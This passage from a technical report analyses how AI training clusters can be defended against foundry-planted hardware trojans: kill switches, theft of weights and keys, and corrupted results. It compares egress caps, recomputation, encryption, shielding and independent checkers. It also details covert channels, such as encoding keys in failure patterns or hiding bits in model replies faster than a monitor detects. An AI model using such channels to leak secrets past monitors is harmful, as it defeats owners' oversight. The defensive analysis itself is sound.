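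Like an accelerator's attestation, a root of trust can miss a foundry trojan, because the trojan can leave the firmware unchanged. Zhang and colleagues object to the Trusted Platform Module, a common security chip, on the related ground that knowing who made a component doesn't make it secure.

The protection is weakest when the root of trust is part of the suspect die, because the foundry can then alter it along with everything around it. Publishing the design doesn't solve this. Baker and colleagues note that someone would still have to confirm that the published block is connected to the rest of the chip and isn't a decoy.

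Roots of trust also have ordinary flaws. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's roots of trust and confidential-computing features. Roots of trust are still useful against malicious firmware, including firmware on the checkers, but they are another possible kill switch because they can prevent a server from starting.

### What checkers do against each payload

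| Checker | Kill switch | Exfiltration | Result corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egress cap at the cluster's boundary | No effect on accelerators, but can cut outside links | Limits theft of weights, no useful effect on keys | No effect |
| Interlock in the network controller | Makes it worse | Limits it on the links it controls | Limits repeated errors if it recomputes a random sample |
| Network tap with recomputation | No effect | No effect, except to raise an alarm | Limits repeated errors |
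| TrustGuard's Sentry | Makes it worse | Stops it in the content of outputs | Stops wrong outputs from leaving |
| Verifiable ASICs | Makes it worse | Stops it in the content of outputs | Stops it in suitable computations |
| Myst | Makes it worse without a backup group | Stops theft of the key it holds | Outside its scope for AI results |
| Root of trust | Makes it worse if it controls start-up | No effect | No effect |

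These ratings assume a sound checker. No checker can make a dead accelerator run, so none rates better than "no effect" against a kill switch.

TrustGuard and verifiable ASICs work well against both exfiltration and corruption because they accept only one correct output for each input, so an altered chip can't hide data in the content of its output. In AI work, rounding makes several outputs acceptable, and an altered chip can hide some data by choosing among them.

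Wahby and colleagues warn that an altered chip could also leak data by failing checks in a pattern hidden among ordinary hardware faults. The position of one failure in a series of 1,024 results can encode 10 bits, so 26 such series could encode a 256-bit key. To prevent this, the owner can keep the record of failures inside the building and send results out on a fixed schedule.

### Who checks the checker?

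A checker is also a chip, so it may need checking too, but the chain of checkers can end with one that the owner is able to inspect. The checker only has to be harder to compromise than the accelerator, and compromising one must not make it easy to compromise the other.

One option is to make the checker on an old manufacturing process, where microscope inspection is more reliable. Wahby and colleagues suggest using an existing processor made before trojans became a concern. Whether an old chip is fast enough depends on the job. Almost any chip can count 12,700 bits per second at a cluster's boundary, but a chip that handles 800 Gbit/s next to an accelerator probably needs a much newer process.

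Petrie and Aarne also suggest FPGAs. Their regular structure may make irregularities easier to spot, and the owner can load different versions of the same logic, so the foundry can't know which part of the chip will do what. The fixed parts, such as the circuits that send and receive data, could still contain a kill switch.

An open design lets outsiders look for backdoors the designer put in, and gives inspectors a reference to compare the finished chip against. But it also helps an attacker at the foundry, who would otherwise have to work out what each wire does. Open designs are therefore valuable mainly when the finished chips are also inspected.

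Inspection that destroys the chip is more practical for checkers than for accelerators because an owner needs few checkers at the boundary and they can be cheap. Suppose the owner buys 100 checkers, destroys and examines 95 at random, and installs the other five. If inspection catches every alteration, an attacker who altered one chip has a 5% chance of getting it installed. With two altered chips, the chance that neither is found is 0.2%. The same procedure for 100,000 accelerators would mean buying two million. Imaging 95 chips is also expensive. Baker and colleagues say that laboratories could speed up the work by scanning all the layers at once, each on a separate copy of the chip, though that would use up even more chips.

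The owner can also combine checkers from different suppliers. Two egress caps in series have the same trade-off as two encryptors, since an attacker has to compromise both to exceed the limit but only one to block the connection. Petrie and Aarne propose three guarantee processors that vote, so an attacker has to compromise two, either to let forbidden data through or to block permitted data. The vote-counting circuit then becomes a single point of failure. Petrie and Aarne also concede that using several processors may make it easier for a single compromised one to sabotage the accelerators.

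### A checker that can block traffic

Any checker that can stop bad data can also stop good data. Suppose a cluster's accelerators have a 5% chance of containing a kill switch, and the owner puts the same model of interlock in front of each one. If that interlock model has an independent 1% chance of containing a kill switch, the chance that someone can stop the whole cluster rises to 1 − 0.95 × 0.99 ≈ 6%.

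An altered accelerator can also stop a cluster's work by producing wrong results, even if the checker works correctly, because the checker will block them. Wahby and colleagues say that the checking chip may need a fail-safe "such as a kill switch" for this situation, and Zhang and colleagues do not guarantee that a system protected by TrustGuard stays available. For most owners, a visible stop is still better than months of training on corrupted results.

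Where a checker sits determines how much it disrupts the cluster if it fails. Checks for wrong results can usually run on copies of the data, so a failed checker doesn't interrupt training, though the owner loses the protection until someone replaces it. Only the device that limits outgoing data has to be able to block traffic, and it can sit at the cluster's boundary. If it fails, training inside continues, but staff and customers outside lose access until the owner installs a tested spare of a different model.

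## Which combinations cover which payloads, and what none covers

In the table, (E) marks a rating that an experiment at least partly supports. The other ratings rest on reasoning. All ratings assume that the defense's own hardware is sound and that only the accelerators hold the link encryption keys.

| Defense | Kill switch in accelerators | Kill switch in network silicon | Exfiltration by accelerators | Exfiltration by network silicon | Corruption by accelerators | Corruption by network silicon |
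|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Stops live commands, no effect on other triggers | Stops live commands, no effect on other triggers | Stops leaks over networks | Stops leaks over networks | No effect: needs no way out | No effect: needs no way out |
| Egress cap | No effect: needs no way out | No effect: needs no way out | Limits theft of weights, no useful effect on keys | Limits theft of weights, no useful effect on keys | No effect: needs no way out | No effect: needs no way out |
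| Shielding | No effect, unless the command comes by radio | No effect, unless the command comes by radio | Limits leaks through emissions | Limits leaks through emissions | No effect: errors travel by cable | No effect: errors travel by cable |
| Mixed suppliers | Limits it to one supplier's share | Limits it if each supplier's network can run alone | Makes it worse: more possible leakers | Makes it worse, unless traffic is encrypted | No effect until the chips check each other | No effect: any switch can alter what it carries |
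| Link encryption | No effect: the chip can stop itself | No effect: a switch can drop messages | No effect: the chip holds the keys | Stops theft of message contents | No effect: the chip authenticates its own errors | Stops it: receivers reject altered messages |
| Recomputation | No effect: dead chips stay dead | No effect: the network stays down | Limits data hidden in replies (E) | No effect: the chip can send packets of its own | Limits repeated errors, misses rare ones (E) | Limits repeated errors if it covers received data |
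| Independent checkers | Makes it worse if they can block traffic | Makes it worse if they can block traffic | Limits leaks on the links they control | Limits leaks if they sit beyond the network chip | Limits repeated errors | Limits repeated errors if they see received data |
| Spares and portable checkpoints | Limits lost time | Limits lost time if the spares include switches | Makes it worse: more copies to guard | No effect if the copies travel encrypted | Limits lost work once someone notices | Limits lost work once someone notices |

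Experiments support only two of the 48 ratings, and neither experiment included a hardware trojan. Rinberg and colleagues measured how much data a compromised server could hide in a model's replies, and Ma and colleagues compared servers with accidental faults. Other researchers have measured related quantities, such as how far weights compress or how much encryption slows training. Those measurements help an owner choose settings but don't show that a defense holds against an attacker.

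No row helps in all six columns. *A CRISPR-Cas-Inspired Mechanism for Detecting Hardware Trojans in FPGA Devices* (2020) makes a similar point about majority voting among chips from different vendors, which can override a wrong result but does not stop an altered chip from leaking information.

### The smallest combination for each payload

A defense against kill switches has to let the owner finish the run after the chips stop. It can't depend on blocking triggers, because the attacker can pick one that the owner hasn't blocked. Finishing the run requires checkpoints that load on other hardware, plus accelerators and network parts without the trojan. The run has to start over if there are no such checkpoints, and the surviving accelerators can't train together without a second kind of network switch. The alternative chips can be in daily use or in storage. Isolation is worth adding to this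 minimum because it keeps the attacker from using a live command to choose when the chips stop.

To protect weights, the owner has to limit every path out of the building. An egress cap covers the networks, shielding covers emissions, and destroying retired parts covers discarded hardware. The owner doesn't need link encryption inside the building, since the cap counts every outgoing bit no matter which chip sent it, but does need it if traffic between two of the owner's buildings runs over a cable that someone could tap. A public service needs a loose cap, so its owner also has to replay its replies on a trusted server.

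Keys are harder to protect, because nothing in the table stops an altered accelerator from leaking a key through a permitted output. The owner can either close every output or keep master keys out of the accelerators and divide them among chips from several suppliers, as Mavroudis and colleagues do.

To defend against result corruption, the owner needs to recompute a sample of the accelerators' work on hardware that doesn't share their errors. The owner also needs authenticated links, so that switches can't alter results unnoticed, and checkpoints from before the first error.

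A reserve cluster of another design can recompute samples during normal operation to check for corrupted results, and take over the run if the main accelerators stop. An owner who wants to cover all three payloads needs this reserve cluster, spare switches of another design, portable checkpoints, authenticated encryption between accelerators, an egress cap, shielding and destruction of retired parts.

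Owners who can't get a second kind of accelerator have a weaker option. *Software Variants for Hardware Trojan Detection and Resilience in COTS Processors* (2021) proposes rewriting blocks of a program into variants that should give the same result, running them one after another on a single processor, and taking a majority vote among three executions. The earlier SAFER PATH technique instead runs one program on processors from several vendors. For AI work, the owner could rescale or reorder the numbers before repeating a calculation. Repeating 1% of the work twice would take about 2% of the cluster's capacity. But the method doesn't count as a limit, because the vote fails if the rewriting leaves the trigger intact, as it would if the trigger counted running time.

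### Where the defenses get in each other's way

A second supplier adds a possible leaker even if its chips only check a small sample. Suppose the owner divides the model into 100 parts and has the second supplier's chips recompute one randomly chosen part at each training step. On average, all 100 parts will have passed through those chips after

100 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100) ≈ 519 steps,

which is a tiny fraction of a run with 100,000 steps. Late in training, when the weights barely change, that is enough for a nearly complete copy. The checking cluster therefore belongs behind the same egress cap as the accelerators it checks.

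Monitors can't read encrypted traffic without the keys, and giving a monitor every key would let one more chip access the weights. If the accelerators change keys often, the tap can instead store a random sample of encrypted messages, and the accelerators can then reveal only the keys for that sample. They have to publish a hash of each key beforehand. Otherwise an altered chip could prepare a message that also decrypts to something harmless under a different key, which AES-GCM doesn't rule out, and reveal that key instead. This scheme needs support from the accelerator's supplier.

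Checkers can also fail by raising false alarms. One goal of the interlock design in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) is to keep false alarms rare. In a large cluster, they have to be very rare. If each of 100,000 checkers wrongly blocks its accelerator once in ten years, the cluster suffers about 27 false blocks a day. Each one can hold up the whole run until software works around it.

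Several defenses also use capacity that training needs. If encryption makes each step 12% longer, about what Asad and Grunseid measured on one server, and recomputation takes 1% of the accelerators, a 60-day run takes 60 × 1.12 ÷ 0.99 ≈ 68 days. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that AI developers would typically consider 1 to 2% extra cost a significant burden, with the threshold rising to 5% if regulations require the expense and 20% if senior leaders support it. If that guess is right, few companies would accept a 13% longer run unless a senior leader was worried about foundry attacks.

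### One cluster, four attacks

An example cluster has 100,000 equally fast accelerators, 60,000 from supplier A and 40,000 from supplier B, connected by switches from a single supplier. It is training a model with a trillion one-byte weights and has 60 days left. Each supplier's chips handle the whole model. An egress cap limits outgoing data to 12,700 bits per second, and the accelerators encrypt and authenticate their traffic. Each supplier's chips recompute 1% of the work done by the other's. The run saves a portable checkpoint every hour. The owner can get a different model of switch working within 21 days but has no reserve accelerators.

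If a kill switch stops all of A's chips, 40% of capacity is left and the run takes 60/0.4 = 150 days, plus up to an hour of repeated work. If replacements for A's chips arrive after 90 days, the run has by then completed 36 days' worth of work and finishes on day 114. Until then, the owner has no chips of another design to check B's results. B's chips can still check one another, but they may all make the same errors. For an owner who suspects a wider attack, training for months without a sound check could be worse than the delay.

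If B's chips leak the weights, B's smaller share of the cluster doesn't help, because its chips together handle the whole model. The egress cap does help, because it lets out only about 8 gigabytes in 60 days, or 8% of the model if the attacker can compress it tenfold to 100 gigabytes. But the cap doesn't protect a 256-bit key, which gets out in 20 milliseconds.

Matching corruption in both suppliers' chips is worse. If a common cause has put the same data-triggered error into both designs, each supplier's chips confirm the other's wrong results. Let *d* be the chance that a check reveals an error when it looks at a corrupted piece. With a fraction *f* of the work checked, the chance of catching at least one of *m* corrupted pieces is

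*P* = 1 − (1 − *fd*)ᵐ.

If the errors match perfectly, *d* is zero and no amount of checking helps. If they differ in one case out of 100, then *fd* = 0.0001, and the owner has a 95% chance of catching a corrupted piece only after about 30,000 of them, compared with 300 if the errors differed every time. Combining gradients with a median doesn't help either. In this cluster it would fail even if only A's chips were altered, because they make up more than half.

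Finally, suppose the switches shut down. All 100,000 accelerators still work, but the run stops until the replacement switches are ready, and it finishes after 81 days. The delay is shorter than the one A's shutdown causes only because the owner prepared the replacement in advance.

### Changing one design choice at a time

| Change | What improves | What gets worse |
|---|---|---|
| Split the accelerators 50:50 | The worst shutdown of one supplier leads to 120 days instead of 150 | Losing B's chips leads to 120 days instead of 100 |
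| Use three suppliers, with a third each | The worst shutdown leads to 90 days, and a median works if only one supplier's chips are altered | One more possible leaker and one more version of the software |
| Add a reserve worth 20% of capacity, ready in 10 days | After A's shutdown the run takes 103 days | More machines that handle the weights |
| Connect every server to two networks with different switches | A switch shutdown leads to about 66 days instead of 81 | Two sets of firmware and maintenance staff |
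| Raise the egress cap to 1 Mbit/s | Staff outside can receive more data | Theft of the compressed weights takes 9 days instead of two years |
| Let each supplier's chips check only their own kind | Results can match exactly, so there is no tolerance to hide in | A trojan in one supplier's chips can escape every check |
| Check results on slower chips from another foundry | The owner can catch matching errors in A's and B's chips | Checking 1% of the work takes 10,000 chips if each is a tenth as fast |

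The figure of 66 days assumes that each network normally carries half the traffic and that accelerators spend 10% of each step waiting for data. Losing half the bandwidth doubles the wait, so each step takes 10% longer. Using two networks is probably the best value in the table, because a cluster has far fewer switches than accelerators and the change requires little modification to the accelerators' software.

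Checking results on slower chips is the only change here that works against a trojan in both suppliers' accelerators. Checking 0.1% of the work instead of 1% would reduce the number of checking chips from 10,000 to 1,000, but the trojan would then have to corrupt about 3,000 pieces of work, instead of 300, before the owner had a 95% chance of catching one. The lower rate is still useful against steady degradation, which produces many errors, but almost useless against a few changed weights.

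### Attacks that escape every combination

All the defenses against kill switches assume that some usable chips don't contain the trojan. A foundry-level attacker could break that assumption by putting a timer that survives power loss into every supplier's accelerators. Other operators' chips might stop on the same day, so the owner couldn't rent capacity from them, and everyone would be ordering replacements at once. Buying chips from separate foundries would help most. A stockpile also helps if its chips come from another foundry or were made before the attack. At the $30,000 per H100 that Baker and colleagues use, a reserve of 20,000 accelerators costs $600 million. Keeping an old cluster that the owner would otherwise sell is cheaper, though one with a fifth of the main cluster's capacity would need 300 days to finish work that takes the main cluster 60.

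An egress cap works only if the secret is much larger than the permitted output, which isn't true of a key. Monitoring the replies doesn't solve this, because a key can escape before the monitor detects the leak. In tests by Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues, an attacker who knew the random seed hid 0.047 bits per token in replies from Qwen3-32B, and the monitor caught every stream, after a median of 30 responses. But judging by the average response length implied by the paper's error counts, a 256-bit key would escape at that rate in about 12 responses. At 0.010 bits per token, the key would take about 56 responses to escape, and the monitor caught only 5.6% of streams within 250. After an alarm, the owner can still change the key, and a stolen key is of little use without the files it opens.

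Recomputation assumes that the second result is right and that any harmful difference is large enough to notice. Identical errors in both suppliers' chips break the first assumption, and errors within the rounding tolerance break the second. A checker from a separate foundry can catch the identical errors, but only exact arithmetic can expose those hidden by the rounding tolerance. The checking could also take place elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, discuss re-running part of a country's declared AI work in a data center that both sides of an agreement trust, which they call a tall order. A company could ask another operator with different chips to repeat a sample of its work, but it would have to send that operator weights and training data.

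An attacker who controls the checker can defeat it. For example, an altered egress cap could let extra data through while reporting normal traffic. The owner therefore needs to know more about the checker than about the accelerator. Because an owner needs few checkers, destructively inspecting a large sample is feasible. Mavroudis and colleagues suggest buying chips from companies known to run their own factories, which removes the risk from an outside foundry but not from a dishonest employee. The US government's Trusted Foundry program vets chip makers, but Thiergart and colleagues note that private companies can't use it unless they are contracting for the government. They think it could be useful for some components if the government cooperates. A simple device that limits bandwidth seems a good candidate.

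The last assumption is that the attacker is outside the building. Someone inside could hide a receiver next to the racks, bring in a trigger on a USB stick or carry out a drive. A 100-gigabyte copy of the model fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail. Shielding the room doesn't protect against a receiver inside it, but shielding the racks weakens the signal that reaches the receiver. The SL5 draft specifies 100 decibels of shielding, which cuts a signal's power by a factor of ten billion. A signal across one megahertz that was as strong as the noise before shielding could then carry about 0.00014 bits per second, so a 256-bit key would take around three weeks to send, compared with three minutes at 60 decibels. A receiver close to the rack would pick up a stronger signal and need less time. The other defenses depend on people. The draft requires that at least two authorized staff always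 be present and that everyone else, including suppliers' technicians, be escorted. Thiergart and colleagues concede that private companies are limited in how well they can vet their staff and may need help from the government.

### How much each payload gives away

Using a kill switch exposes it, because thousands of dead chips of the same design point to that design, and every other owner will start looking for the cause. The attacker can probably use it only once, so it makes most sense in a war or similar crisis, when exposure matters less than the damage.

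Theft can continue for months if nobody notices. Rinberg and colleagues argue that any detection scheme forces the attacker to choose between risking discovery and leaking slowly enough to stay hidden. In their example of a fast leak, 10,000 compromised servers each send out a ten-thousandth of the weights, and could finish before anyone can react. A leak that takes days or weeks gives staff a chance to intervene. An egress cap prevents the fast leak even if nobody is monitoring.

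Result corruption is the easiest payload for an attacker to deny, unless the trojan is triggered by data and the chip's owner has saved the inputs. The owner can then reproduce the error on any other copy of the chip, in front of witnesses. Such a trojan is still hard to notice, but once someone notices it, the evidence is unusually good, and much better than what dead chips provide about what killed them. Amgain and colleagues write that the failures their trojan causes are nearly impossible to trace because they look like a random hardware glitch. That is plausible for the small devices they study, where nobody records every input, but a training cluster can keep such a record.

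Even good evidence may not show whether the designer, the foundry, an employee or a government behind any of them was responsible. It matters how many people at the foundry would have to know. Someone with experience in hardware manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many people would normally know about a change to an existing chip's mask, the pattern used to print the chip. Such changes go through approval software, a paper trail and several layers of sign-off. Dorschel and colleagues describe a single person swapping cells in the layout files unnoticed. Both accounts can be true if the swap happens before the approvals, or if the approvers don't compare the files with the designer's originals. Buyers could ask a foundry to make that comparison and let an outsider observe it.

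Deterrence works best against kill switches, because the victims will certainly know something happened. A foundry that depends on its customers has a strong reason to prevent such an attack, although the customers can't easily leave if no other foundry can make their chips. Deterrence is weakest against slow theft, which the victims may never discover.

### Are layers enough if the chips are insecure?

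Researchers who study how countries could verify AI agreements also need reliable answers from chips they don't trust. Baker and colleagues are cautiously hopeful. Their six layers of verification are largely independent. Besides the network taps and sensors, some of which owners could add to insecure chips, one layer uses security features in the AI chips and three rely on whistleblower programs, interviews and intelligence agencies. The team found plausible answers to every circumvention tactic it identified, but expects that determined states could get around the technical layers until much more research is done. Scher and Thiergart are also hopeful, because they think physical access, such as inspectors visiting data centers, can often replace technology that isn't ready.

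The SL5 draft warns that a backdoor added during manufacturing bypasses all other security mechanisms, which seems to contradict this. Lisa Thiergart co-wrote both that draft and the hopeful report with Scher, which suggests that the two positions are easier to reconcile than they look. The warning appears in a section on protecting accelerators from tampering, and it is right about mechanisms inside the accelerator, such as encryption, attestation and memory isolation. Read literally, it is too broad, because a trojan in an accelerator can't change a bandwidth limit enforced by a sound device at the boundary. The draft itself relies on that limit to hold even if other mechanisms fail.

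The draft also has owners test a sample of accelerators before accepting them, but a chip with a dormant trojan would pass. The tests confirm, for instance, that the chip blocks the host from its memory and rejects unsigned firmware.

How far the hope applies to a company defending its own cluster depends on how much error the company can tolerate. An inspector looking for a secret training run needs to notice thousands of chips working for months, and can miss a small fraction of what they do. Baker and colleagues say their external devices suit situations where significant error is acceptable. An owner trying to prevent bulk theft of weights can also tolerate some error, since leaking a few percent of a model does limited harm, but an owner protecting a key can't, because leaking 256 bits is enough to lose it.

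The layers also have to fail independently. If each of the six misses a violation 30% of the time, and they are independent, all six miss it only 0.07% of the time. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that a single foundry-level attacker has defeated all three technical layers. The chance that all three miss the violation is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.3³ ≈ 7.6%. Adding the three layers that rely on people lowers this to about 0.2%, because altering a chip doesn't stop a whistleblower from reporting the violation. These numbers are invented, but the example suggests that a buyer worried about a shared foundry may gain more from a reporting channel for the foundry's employees than from another monitoring chip made there.

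Owners will have to rely on defenses outside the accelerator for years. Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with a built-in checker would displace those without one in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after the manufacturer starts work. Even then, the same factory would make both the accelerator and its checker.
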